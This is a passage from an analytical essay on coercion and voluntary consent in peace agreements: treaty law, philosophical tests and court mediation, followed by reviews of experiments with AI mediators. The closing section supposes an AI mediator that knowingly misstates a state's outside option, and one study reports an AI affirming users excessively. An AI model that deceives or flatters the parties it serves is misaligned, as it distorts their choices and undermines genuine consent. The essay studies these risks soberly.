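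Ruffa makes a similar point about Lebanon, where UN commanders occasionally sent a rapid reaction force to the border with Israel. She asks how we can know that the clinics and jobs kept the peace when deterrence was also present. Neither prevented war between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, which began exchanging fire in October 2023 and were in open war a year later, with the peacekeepers still between them. In August 2025, the Security Council voted to end the mission's mandate on 31 December 2026.

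The Central African Republic is the clearest test because French and American troops, who had arrived before the UN mission began, left while the UN stayed. In a review of Howard's book, Carvalho and Duarte (2020) explain that these troops handled offensive force and deterrence, which let the peacekeepers concentrate on other work. When the troops withdrew, the peacekeepers took over the fighting, and their other forms of power weakened.

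This supports Howard's claim that peacekeepers become less persuasive once they start attacking people. It also suggests that the peacekeepers could avoid this earlier because French and American soldiers were doing the attacking. Howard recommends that military forces specialise in compelling people while UN peacekeepers rely on persuasion, inducement and coercion short of attack. Her proposal still needs someone to supply the force, at least in the more violent wars.

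In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Mark Peceny and William Stanley question whether forceful guarantees are necessary to end civil wars. El Salvador's rebels disarmed in 1992 under a UN mission made up mainly of observers, police and civilians, and the war has not resumed. The rebels could disarm without foreign troops to protect them partly because the United States, the government army's main sponsor, had cut some of its military aid and was pressing for a settlement.

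### When a mission leaves

Fortna finds that peacekeeping is associated with a lower risk of war even when she includes the years after a mission has left. This suggests that peacekeepers can help create a self-enforcing agreement, perhaps because the parties have by then merged their armies or held an election. But the UN prefers to leave when a country is calm, so some of the peace after a departure may reflect that timing rather than the mission's work. When outsiders leave on a fixed schedule instead, fighting can resume soon after they withdraw, as Walter describes in Laos and Vietnam in the 1970s.

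The UN mission's departure from Mali in 2023 was neither prompted by success nor scheduled long in advance. The mission had arrived in 2013, and from 2015 it supported a peace agreement between the government and mostly Tuareg rebels in the north. Jihadist groups, which had not signed the agreement or consented to the mission, repeatedly attacked the mission. More than 300 of its members died from attacks, accidents and illness.

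Army officers took power in Mali in 2020 and later hired Russian mercenaries. In June 2023, the government told the UN peacekeepers to leave without delay. Two weeks later, the Security Council ended the mission's mandate and gave the peacekeepers six months to withdraw.

The United Nations' *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), a training text, presents the withdrawal as an example of impartiality and mentions that someone shot at a UN aircraft as it was landing. But impartiality was hard to maintain because the army and the rebels both wanted the bases the peacekeepers were leaving. At the end of October, the UN left Kidal, the rebels' stronghold, and the rebels moved into its camp. Two weeks later, the army and the mercenaries captured the town. In January 2024, the government formally ended the 2015 agreement.

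The mission's departure made this fighting easier, but it may not have been the main cause. A government that intended to retake the north by force had good reason to expel the peacekeepers first, so that intention could explain both the withdrawal and the war. The agreement was already in trouble, and the mission had not made it self-enforcing in eight years.

Mali also shows a weakness in any guarantee that depends on the host government's consent. The rebels needed protection from the government, but the government could end it by asking the UN to leave. Most of the rebels had never disarmed, so they could keep fighting. If they had disarmed in 2015, they would have faced the army in 2023 without weapons or peacekeepers.

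## When an agreement made under pressure is voluntary

A government may sign a treaty because it likes the terms or because it is afraid to refuse them. International law treats a treaty signed out of fear as void only if the fear came from certain kinds of threat. Philosophers looking for a more general test disagree about whether to examine the threat, the choices the government had left, or the power of whoever made the threat.

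### Force and the law of treaties

Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) deals with threats against the person who signs for a state. If foreign agents threaten to hurt a negotiator's daughter unless he signs, his signature has no legal effect. The convention is based on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists. The commentary to those articles also covers a threat to ruin the negotiator's career by exposing a private indiscretion.

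Article 52 deals with threats against the state itself. It makes a treaty void if force that is unlawful under the UN Charter, or the threat of such force, "procured" the treaty's conclusion.

One night in March 1939, Nazi leaders physically threatened the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, until he signed a treaty making Bohemia and Moravia a German protectorate, according to *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a scholarly commentary on Article 51. Hitler also threatened to bomb Prague that night. Today the threats to Hácha would fall under Article 51 and the threat to the city under Article 52.

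Until the twentieth century, only the threats to Hácha himself would have mattered legally, because a negotiator who signs to save his own life is acting for himself and not for his state. Military pressure on the state did not count, since a king who signs because his army is losing is still deciding for his kingdom. Jurists also accepted war as a lawful way to settle disputes, so they had no objection to a treaty that recorded the result.

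The view that treaties imposed by force are binding became hard to defend once states had outlawed war. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) traces the change to the Paris Peace Pact of 1928 and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, after which the League of Nations told its members not to recognise treaties obtained by breaking the pact. The UN Charter of 1945 banned the threat or use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If treaties obtained by unlawful force were valid, an aggressor could make its victim sign over what it was forbidden to take by invasion. Lawful force does not void a treaty, so a state that repels an invasion can usually hold the invader to the peace terms.

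In most countries, a contract signed under duress stands until the victim cancels it. But a treaty that falls under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties never has legal force, even if the victim later seems content with it. The International Law Commission wanted the victim to decide, once free of the threat, whether to make a new treaty on the same terms. The victim cannot, however, keep only the clauses it likes, because the whole treaty is void. Duties that exist independently of the treaty, such as the aggressor's duty to stop attacking, still apply.

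Some members of the Commission wanted the rule to cover threats "to strangle the economy of a country". The Commission limited it to force that violates the Charter and left the exact meaning of that phrase to later practice. At the treaty conference in Vienna, the Soviet bloc and many poorer states tried again to add economic and political pressure, but most industrialised democracies resisted. As a compromise, the conference condemned the use of military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty in a separate declaration, which the United Nations (1969) sent to its members. The conference did not say in the declaration that such a treaty would be void.

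The narrow rule had a practical justification. Some jurists already feared that governments would invent claims of coercion to escape their treaties, and governments use trade and money to press each other in almost every negotiation. But the rule makes less sense from the victim's side. A tariff that puts a tenth of a country out of work may be harder to resist than a threat to shell an uninhabited island, yet only the threat of shelling can void a treaty. Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025) argues that economic pressure should count when its effects are as grave as those of armed force, but concedes that most commentators read the rule more narrowly.

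Lawyers also disagree about how closely the force must be connected to a treaty to make it void. On a broad reading, Ukraine's concessions in a settlement with Russia would be void if Russia's unlawful invasion significantly influenced Ukraine's decision. On the strict reading in EJIL: Talk!'s *Red lines in a grey zone*, they would be void only if Ukraine had become unable to resist the pressure, and it has so far refused some of the proposed terms. Rasmussen looks for a direct link between the force and the treaty, which a long ceasefire or a troop withdrawal could weaken. Rasmussen still considers a treaty void if it transfers territory to the aggressor.

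No state has yet used Article 52 to void a peace treaty, so these readings remain largely untested. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026) finds the same uncertainty about a possible US-Iran agreement.

### When the threat comes from the mediator

In the dam dispute, only the two small states would be parties to the treaty. If the great power threatened to bomb whichever state refused to sign, could one of them later call the treaty void, even though the other had made no threats?

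The wording of Articles 51 and 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties suggests that a mediator's threat could invalidate a treaty between two weaker states. Neither article specifies who has to make the threat, whereas the rule on bribing a negotiator applies only to bribes from "another negotiating State". The International Law Commission also meant the rule on force to protect a state coerced into joining a multilateral treaty, where most of the other parties may be innocent. However, its commentary describes the victim's later dealings with "the State which coerced it" as if that state were always the treaty partner. Invalidating the treaty would also deprive the other weaker state of an agreement it had signed in good faith. The victim still has the better case, because a threat of bombing destroys its freedom to refuse the treaty, no matter who makes the threat.

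The law is less clear about a mediator that exploits someone else's violence. In early 2025, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine while seeking both a peace deal and rights to Ukrainian minerals. Just Security argues that Russia's invasion could make a minerals treaty void, because it does not matter who used the force if it produced the signature. Other commentators say Article 52 does not cover a third state that takes advantage of an attack. The United States and Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April 2025.

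The broader reading would cover many cases. The American warning to Izetbegović at Dayton, for example, worked because his country was at war. Mediators often use a war in this way, and a rule that voided every resulting treaty would threaten many agreements that few people want to undo.

The law on coerced treaties does not cover most of the pressure that mediators use. Threats to raise tariffs or end aid do not involve armed force. Force that the Security Council has authorised is lawful, although NATO had no such authority for its threat at Rambouillet. Rasmussen thinks the Council can even approve a coerced agreement afterwards, which would help a mediator with allies on the Council. Practice Source's *A Legal Framework for a Russia-Ukraine Peace Agreement* points out that agreements that end civil wars are generally not treaties, because at least one party is not a state. Article 52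 therefore would not have protected either side at Arusha or in Aceh.

### One threat and four tests

Threatening to end aid is usually lawful, so we cannot use the law to decide whether a government that gives in has agreed voluntarily. Suppose the great power in the dam dispute has given each small state 15 million a year in aid for a decade, and now says it will end the aid to both unless both sign. The richer state could replace the money with a small tax, but the poorer one uses it to feed people in the dry season and has no other donor.

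Each state would have refused any share of the dam's income below 40 million while its aid was safe. Now that the aid is under threat, each will accept 25 million. Each would also accept 25 million if the mediator had instead offered a new reward for signing, equal in value to the threatened aid. We can tell the threat from the reward only by asking what would have happened if the mediator had said nothing.

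The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a comparison of this kind in his essay "Coercion" (1969). In his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if accepting it leaves them better off. The small states expected their aid to continue, so the great power was threatening them, and a state that signed to keep the aid was coerced. If the aid had been due to end that year, a proposal to renew it for states that signed would have been an offer.

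A mediator could exploit this by cancelling the aid in January, supposedly to save money, and offering in March to restore it in return for signatures. Nozick knew that the normal course of events can be a poor standard. In one of his examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This improves on the slave's normal day, but the owner should not be beating him at all. Nozick suggested that when the normal course differs from the morally required one, we should judge the proposal against whichever course the person receiving it would prefer.

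Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), made the moral standard central. Drawing on how American courts treat contracts and confessions, he argued that a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to leave someone worse off than he has a right to be and he has no reasonable alternative to accepting it. If a lifeguard demands $10,000 to save a drowning swimmer, he is coercing the swimmer, because saving him is the lifeguard's job.

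By this standard, the poorer state acts under coercion if a contract obliges the great power to provide the aid, but the richer state does not, because it can manage without the money. If the aid was a gift, the great power may normally stop it, so it is only driving a hard bargain. That changes if the great power has a duty to keep people from starving, and the governments may well disagree about whether it does. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a further objection to moralised tests, pointing out that a prisoner serving a just sentence is still not in prison voluntarily.

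Serena Olsaretti avoids this problem in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). In her view, a choice is voluntary unless a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. She imagines a woman who is free to leave a desert city but does not stay voluntarily, because she would die outside it. Another woman cannot leave her walled city but stays voluntarily, because it has everything she wants. Joseph Raz had similarly argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people are not autonomous if they must devote every choice to survival, like a woman trapped on a small island with a predator.

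Olsaretti would say that the poorer state does not sign voluntarily if it signs because its people would otherwise go hungry, whether the aid was a gift or a contractual right. If it likes the terms and would have signed anyway, its lack of alternatives does not make the agreement involuntary. But a patient who will die without an operation also has no acceptable alternative, and her consent should still count. A choice can therefore be involuntary in Olsaretti's sense and still bind the person who makes it, particularly if the other side did not create the emergency.

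In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit looks at the relationship between the parties instead of the proposal. He argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit would object to the great power's control over the poorer state's food supply even if it had never mentioned the aid. The remedy is to remove that control, for example by paying several years of aid into a fund that the great power cannot touch.

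The table shows how the tests apply to the poorer state if it signs only to keep the aid.

| Test | The aid was a gift that would have continued | A contract guaranteed the aid | The aid was about to end anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick: worse than the expected course? | Coercion | Coercion | Offer |
| Wertheimer: worse than its rights, with no reasonable alternative? | Hard bargaining, unless there is a duty to prevent hunger | Coercion | Hard bargaining, with the same exception |
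| Olsaretti: no acceptable alternative? | Not voluntary | Not voluntary | Not voluntary |
| Pettit: power to interfere at will? | Domination | Domination, unless someone can enforce the contract | Domination |

The philosophers disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Wertheimer's test is the most useful for judging whether the mediator did something wrong, and Olsaretti's for judging how much we can learn from a signature about what a state wants. Pettit's view is less helpful for telling voluntary agreements from involuntary ones, since it makes anything a dependent state signs suspect, but it is the best guide to preventing involuntary agreements.

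One definition counts an agreement as voluntary only if no one used wrongful pressure or removed acceptable alternatives. It combines parts of Wertheimer's test and Olsaretti's, but differs from Olsaretti's when the aid was ending anyway. In that case the great power has removed nothing, so the agreement can count as voluntary even though the poorer state is desperate.

All four tests can miss what happens between the two small states. Because the great power requires both signatures, either state can make the other lose its aid by refusing to sign. The richer state can better withstand losing aid, so the requirement gives it leverage over the poorer one. It may use that leverage to demand a larger share of the dam's income.

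### Threats that nobody makes

Implicit coercion works through what the political scientist Carl Friedrich, in the 1930s, called the "rule of anticipated reactions". Suppose a government in the dam dispute sees a one in three chance that refusing a proposal will bring a 15 million tariff. Refusal then has an expected cost of 5 million, so the government will accept 35 million instead of holding out for 40. If the great power never considered a tariff, the government has given up 5 million to avoid a danger that did not exist.

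Nozick's account of coercion does not cover this, because it requires someone to communicate a threat. Olsaretti's test does if the government signs because it believes it has no acceptable alternative, and Pettit's view fits best. The philosopher David Hoekema likewise argues that coerciveness depends on the harm the victim believes someone has threatened. Timothy Hedeen quotes him in a 2005 review of court mediation, reprinted in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a collection for a federal court in New York.

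Hedeen found an example in New York's mediation centres, which handled about 40,000 cases a year. Judges referred people to these centres but could not require them to take part. One staff member doubted that refusing had any consequences but thought there were "perceptions of consequences". People expected to face the judge again and wanted to be able to say they had tried.

Interviews like these are harder to obtain from governments, so a researcher could instead compare states that face the same proposal but depend on the mediator to different degrees. If the states that sell most of their exports to the mediator accept terms that the others reject, fear may explain it. But close trading partners often want the same things, so following one government over time would be more convincing. If it stops making concessions soon after finding another buyer for its exports, and its other circumstances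 have not changed, it was probably afraid before.

A government may also reveal its fear by giving different answers to different people. If it tells the great power that it can accept 35 million and tells a trusted go-between with no power that it needs 40 million, the gap roughly measures the pressure, though it could also be posturing. Cabinet minutes are better evidence, but they usually stay closed for decades.

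### Pressure to attend and pressure to settle

Many American courts order people to try mediation before a trial. The legal scholar Frank Sander defended this by distinguishing coercion into mediation from coercion within it. He argued that a judge may make people attend and talk, as long as nobody makes them settle.

Pressure gets people to attend mediation. Hedeen cites early American programmes in which 35 per cent of cases reached mediation under low to moderate pressure, 56 per cent under fairly high pressure, and 90 per cent when a prosecutor sponsored the programme and applied very high pressure. Some programmes sent letters on official stationery warning that people who failed to appear could face criminal charges. The programmes handled different kinds of cases, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference.

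Sally Merry, an anthropologist of law, rejected Sander's distinction. She argued that people behave differently in mediation when they know a harsher process will follow if it fails. The New York data give Sander some support. Cases referred by courts were three times as likely to reach mediation as those referred by social services and similar agencies, but less likely to end in agreement. People apparently felt pressure to attend without feeling they had to settle, although the courts may also have sent more difficult cases.

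Merry's argument is stronger when whoever applies the pressure also controls what happens next. A state that joins talks because it fears the great power's tariff will still fear the tariff during the talks. A litigant is in a similar position when the judge mediating a case will also decide it. If the judge says, "I would take that offer", the litigant cannot tell whether this is useful information about the likely ruling or a warning not to be difficult. In McGillicuddy and colleagues' community mediation experiment, mediators were more forceful when they could later decide the case.

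Unlike a great power, a judge has to follow the law, and the loser can usually appeal. Courts can also separate mediating a case from deciding it. German courts, for example, can send a case to a conciliation judge who has no authority to decide it.

A mediator who cannot decide a case may still gain power over the parties by reporting to the person who will decide it. In a Florida divorce case, a woman said the mediator had threatened to tell the judge that the failure to settle was her fault. Some courts require people to mediate in good faith. This rule was meant to stop them from using the talks to fish for information, but it also lets a mediator threaten to report anyone who resists a settlement. American national standards therefore advise mediators to tell the court little more than who attended.

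Other complaints concern pressure during mediation sessions. In a Texas case, the parents of a man whom police had killed settled after a day of mediation and changed their minds that evening. Their lawyer said the mediator had told them about 40 times that they had "zero chance" of winning. In another case, a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure tried to cancel an agreement she had signed after 15 hours of mediation. Only one person won on appeal in the cases of this kind that Hedeen describes, so judges seem less willing to call pressure coercive than people who have experienced it.

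A mediator can also undermine consent without making a threat. James Coben, a law professor and mediator whose articles appear in the same collection, describes mediators who invent a demand from the other side so that they can later appear to have persuaded that side to drop it. A party that makes a concession in return has been deceived into agreeing.

Yet some people want a mediator to push them. After one failed mediation, an insurance adjuster complained that he had been authorised to pay more "but the mediator didn't beat it out of me". Like the leaders Beardsley describes, who want political cover, he wanted someone else to take the blame for a concession. Pressure that a party has asked for does not make its agreement involuntary, but the adjuster's employer, who would have paid the extra money, had not asked for the pressure.

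Posthuma, Dworkin and Swift (2002), in *Mediator Tactics and Sources of Conflict*, twice surveyed union and management representatives after mediated pay disputes involving police officers, teachers and other public employees. The 149 who answered both surveys rated the mediator's tactics in the first and, about two months later, the success of the mediation in the second. The measure of success included whether the dispute was settled, whether the agreement was lasting and whether the parties felt it was their own.

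Success correlated significantly with friendliness (0.34) and avoiding negative emotions (0.40), but not with pressure (-0.09). There was weak evidence that pressure helped when a party was inflexible. But "pressure" meant pushing for compromise and calling demands unrealistic, and these mediators could not punish anyone. The measure of success also combined reaching a settlement with feeling ownership of it, so it might not reveal a case in which pressure produced an agreement that nobody felt was theirs.

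### War is coercive too

Even without a mediator's threats, the parties to a war do not choose freely, because each is already trying to force the other to accept its terms. Someone who objects to the threats may seem to overlook this. A family in a border village may have to choose between staying under shellfire and becoming refugees. A mediator who threatens both governments until they stop fighting restricts what their cabinets can do, but allows the family to go home, plant crops and vote for a party that wants to change the agreement.

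The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui made a related argument for enforcing coerced peace treaties. If the loser could ignore a treaty, the winner would have no reason to stop short of destroying the loser. A recent paper from IFHV, a German institute for the law of peace and armed conflict, makes a similar argument about Ukraine. If Ukraine can consent freely only after Russia halts its attacks, Russia can block any settlement involving Ukrainian concessions by continuing to attack. Rasmussen accepts that a strict rule may prolong some wars but argues that it prevents others, because a government that cannot keep what it conquers has less reason to invade.

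The argument from war is a strong reason to think that pressure can be justified, but it does not show that the resulting agreement is voluntary. When a mediator threatens a warlord until he signs, the warlord signs because of the threat, even if the agreement does a great deal of good. Acknowledging this is better than stretching the word "voluntary" to cover every agreement that saves lives.

A leader's signature does not show that the population agrees. The Dayton Accords contained Bosnia's constitution, which reserved the presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Bosnians never voted on it in a referendum, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it discriminated against citizens such as Jews and Roma, who could not stand for the office. These citizens had gained from the end of the war, but they had to live with terms that others had accepted for them.

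Governments can put an agreement to a vote. According to EJIL: Talk!, Ukrainian law requires a referendum on any treaty that changes the country's territory, and the constitution cannot be amended under martial law. These rules protect Ukrainians from a leader who gives in under pressure and let the leader tell a mediator that he has no power to concede. But if voters expect the bombing to resume after a "no", a "yes" shows only that they prefer the terms to more bombing.

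Even without such a threat, a vote may not settle whose consent matters most. In an October 2016 referendum, Colombians narrowly rejected their government's peace agreement with the FARC rebels. But in Bojayá, where a FARC attack in 2002 had killed dozens of people sheltering in a church, about 96 per cent of voters supported the agreement. The government then renegotiated the terms and had Congress approve them without another referendum.

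### Signs of a voluntary agreement

Since nobody can observe a government's motives directly, an outsider has to rely on what it did and what it was able to do. None of these signs is proof, but each makes it more likely that a party agreed voluntarily:

- **It had refused before.** The party turned down an earlier proposal or left the talks, and the mediator did not punish it.
- **It changed the terms.** The final text differs from the mediator's draft on points that mattered to the party and that the mediator had resisted.
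- **Its aid and trade were safe.** Before the talks, someone other than the mediator guaranteed that they would continue whether or not the party signed.
- **It could check and reconsider.** The party had time, independent advice and a chance to verify what the mediator told it, and it did not use an opportunity to withdraw.
- **It gave the same account in private.** What its leaders told their cabinet or a powerless go-between matches what they told the mediator.
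- **The people who bear the terms approved them.** They voted, and they could have voted "no" without facing a new penalty from the mediator.
- **It kept the agreement when the pressure ended.** The party did not try to reopen the terms after the mediator lost its leverage, even though it had a realistic chance of getting better ones.

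## Experiments with AI mediators

Governments rarely reveal whether they felt free to refuse an agreement, but in an experiment the researcher sets the penalty for refusing. The experiments on AI mediators described here imposed no penalty, so they test what an AI can do by carrying information and drafting terms. Most used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Improving a deal after both sides have signed

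In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 American adults to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. One person played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. Each earned $3, plus up to $3 more depending on how good the final agreement was for them.

Some pairs kept the deal they had negotiated. In the other pairs, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) then interviewed each person privately about what they wanted and proposed a revised agreement. Yang and Nyarko call this model an "information fiduciary" because it receives private information from both people and must not use it against the person who shared it. The revised agreement replaced the original deal only if both people accepted it.

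Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87 per cent). One person refused in nine pairs, and both refused in one. People who had worked with the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who had not. They also thought the agreement was fairer (5.55 compared with 4.84).

The AI kept the price unchanged in 73 of its 75 proposals. It mostly added details, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals included any terms besides the price.

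Interviewing people after they had agreed on a price made it safer for them to be honest. If a buyer admits during the bargaining that she needs the domain by Friday, the seller can hold out for more money. Once they have settled on $2,500, she can tell the AI about her deadline, and it can propose a Friday transfer that suits them both. Fey and Ramsay had shown that a mediator who only collects and passes on what the parties say often achieves no more than direct talks. Yang and Nyarko try to avoid this problem by waiting until the parties' secrets have lost most of their bargaining value.

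The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985, but earlier software had little success with it. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of 163 pairs who had reached inefficient deals. Only 52 pairs entered the second stage, and 21 improved their agreement. People using that kind of software had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas people using the AI only had to give a short interview and answer yes or no.

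Yang and Nyarko conclude that the AI routinely found terms that helped at least one person and hurt neither. People's acceptance is reasonable evidence for this, because anyone who disliked the proposal could keep the original deal. But agreeing was easy, because nobody had to transfer a real domain or carry out the added promises. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people got in the interview.

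Unlike the buyer and seller, two states that share a river will meet again. Even if an AI mediator keeps each state's words secret, its proposals may reveal what a state told it. For example, if the AI proposed that one state receive its money unusually early, the other might guess that its neighbour was short of cash and exploit this in their next dispute.

### Preparing people for a dispute

Many mediators meet each party alone before the talks begin. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI with professional mediators at this stage. The study asked 38 students to imagine a disagreement with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional, for 8 to 10 minutes. No negotiation followed.

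Students' trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Their confidence that everyone would get a good outcome rose by similar amounts. The AI inferred what the students wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

However, the AI affirmed what students said in about 37 per cent of its messages, compared with 19 per cent of the professionals' messages. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (by 0.36). People who come to care more about every issue may find it harder to compromise.

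Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask how the roommates might see things. Only 17 per cent of its messages to 22 new students affirmed them. Trust still rose, but by 0.41 points instead of 0.67, which could have been due to chance.

Bergen and Kraus call the AI's results "broadly comparable" to those of the professionals. This is generous, because they tested whether each group improved, not whether one improved more than the other. With such small groups, even a large difference could go undetected. They also told the AI not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, though it had to admit this if asked. The trust scores may therefore be a poor measure of how much people trust a mediator they know is a machine.

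The AI's skill at inferring preferences could help it find good trades, but it could also make a weak party more vulnerable. In Casella and colleagues' experiment, players chose whether to tell a computer mediator that they were weak. A party has less control over its secrets if the mediator can infer them from ordinary conversation.

### Choosing when to step in

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues compared language models with untrained human mediators. They used a role-play in which a buyer claims to have ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and received a generic one, while the seller denies having promised a Bryant jersey. GPT-4 and people recruited online each read transcripts of these disputes and decided when to intervene and what to say.

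Another 106 people each compared one intervention by the AI with one by a person, without knowing which was which. Of these, 71 preferred the AI's intervention and 35 preferred the person's. They also rated the AI's interventions as more likely to help resolve the dispute (7.39 out of 10, compared with 6.33), although no disputant had received any of the messages.

In a second study, Hale and colleagues put an untrained human mediator into each of 98 live disputes. The mediators spoke up in about 83 per cent of the disputes, and 81 per cent of those ended in agreement, compared with 77 per cent of those where the mediator stayed silent. That difference could easily be due to chance. A newer model, GPT-4o, then read the conversations without the mediators' messages and marked where it would have intervened. In the half of disputes where the human's timing was closest to the AI's, 89 per cent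 ended in agreement, compared with 71 per cent in the other half.

Hale and colleagues see this as a sign that AI could mediate well, but a simpler explanation is that calm disputes tend to end in agreement anyway and also make it easier for the human and the AI to match. Both may stay silent in a calm dispute, which counts as a perfect match, whereas a heated one gives them more reasons to speak and more chances to choose different moments.

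Hale and colleagues also found fewer failures when the human and the AI would have intervened for the same kind of reason, such as a misunderstanding. This is better evidence because it leaves out the disputes in which the human stayed silent. But, as they acknowledge, it does not show how disputants would have reacted to the AI.

### The Habermas Machine

Much of this research follows the Habermas Machine, an AI system for finding common ground in a group. Its developers named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

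Small groups considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a short opinion, and the AI drafted a statement for the whole group. The members criticised the draft, and the AI revised it.

To write a statement, the system produces many drafts. It then predicts how each member would rank them and holds a simulated election to choose the winner. Members preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The human mediators were other participants, so this result does not show that the AI would do better than a professional.

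The system's fairness depends partly on whose views the statements reflect. The first drafts gave the majority and the minority weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority more weight. Members of the majority might object, but a statement that most of the minority rejects does not really express common ground.

Fairness also depends on how well the system predicts each member's preferences. Suppose three members of a group of five prefer draft A and two prefer draft B. If the system wrongly predicts that one of A's supporters prefers B, B wins the simulated election by three votes to two, and the group may never see A. Language models may make more of these mistakes with people who do not write in standard English, so the same people could be repeatedly disadvantaged.

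The operator can also choose how the system combines the rankings, such as by giving everyone equal weight or by protecting whoever is least satisfied. Voting would be of little use in a dispute between two states, because both must consent to a settlement. The Habermas Machine's statements were also not binding, so a member who disliked one lost nothing. The experiments are good evidence that an AI can find wording that people with different views will endorse, but weaker evidence about whether it can divide something that both sides want.

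### Disputes between simulated parties

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to play the parties as well. For *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted six exercises from Harvard's negotiation programme, including a dispute over the price of a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, and GPT-4.1 was the mediator in the main comparison. GPT-4.1 also scored how far the parties agreed.

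The researchers compared talks without a mediator to talks mediated by one of two versions of the AI. The basic version had simple instructions about when and how to speak. The "socially intelligent" version looked for misunderstandings, anger, poor reasoning and communication failures before deciding whether to intervene. The table shows how much the agreement score rose during the talks, in percentage points. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations.

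| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic AI | "Socially intelligent" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more sophisticated AI produced its largest relative improvement when the parties were competing. But when they were avoiding difficult topics, both versions did worse than no mediator. These parties were settling the easy issues first, and an AI that keeps intervening may disrupt this. Liu and colleagues suggest that good mediation can also bring hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers agreement for a while but may produce a stronger settlement later. The simulations were too short to test this.

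Using the same model as mediator and judge could favour the mediator, since the model may rate conversations more highly when they follow its own advice. Liu and colleagues reduced this concern by asking people which of two excerpts showed more agreement. The human answers matched the model's 91 per cent of the time.

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies disputes between people from different cultures. The researchers had a language model write 1,661 conversations, such as one in which a Cypriot and a Singaporean argue about what makes a good neighbour, and decided in advance at which turn each conflict would break out.

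Six language models had to pick the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct answer was always one of six turns, so a random guess would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The models were right 11 to 36 per cent of the time, and most tended to choose too early a turn. Asking them to reason step by step made most of them worse.

After training on 1,503 of the conversations, three of the smaller models found the correct turn at least 91 per cent of the time. They may have learned to recognise a developing conflict, or only how a conversation changes when a researcher instructs the characters to start arguing. Real quarrels often build slowly, and experienced mediators may disagree about when to intervene.

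These results also come from older models. Newer models may time their interventions better, but testing them on simulated parties would leave a more basic problem unsolved.

### Why simulated parties cannot show fear or consent

Lee and colleagues point out that a speaker who sounds more accepting may only be avoiding conflict or saving face. This problem is especially serious in a study of coercion. A language model playing a delegate from one of the small states in the dam dispute might write that the delegate welcomes the great power's proposal, but the model has no exports to lose and no voters to face. If a researcher instructs it to play a delegate who fears a tariff, it will write what a frightened delegate might say. But a small change in the instructions might produce a defiant delegate instead, and neither version shows how a real one would behave.

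The model's acceptance of an agreement cannot substitute for human consent either, because the researcher chose the model's goals and nobody has to live under the agreement.

One advantage of simulations over diplomatic records is that the researcher knows each party's outside option. If a simulated state is told it can get 40 million without a deal but accepts 35 million, something other than its stated interests led it to agree. Researchers could use such cases to find messages that seem to lead parties to accept bad agreements, then test those messages on people. The simulations alone cannot show how often people would give in.

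### Persuasion as a form of power

An AI mediator that cannot punish may still influence what the parties think will happen if they refuse a deal. Each state in the dam dispute expects 40 million a year without an agreement. If the mediator convinces one of them that it would get only 30 million, that state will accept 30 million, just as it would under the threat of a 10 million tariff. If the lower estimate is correct, the mediator has saved the state from a mistake, but if the mediator knows the estimate is wrong, it has deceived the state into an agreement that is not voluntary. The state could lose just as much if the AI makes an honest mistake.

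Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI therefore influenced people's behavior as well as their stated views.

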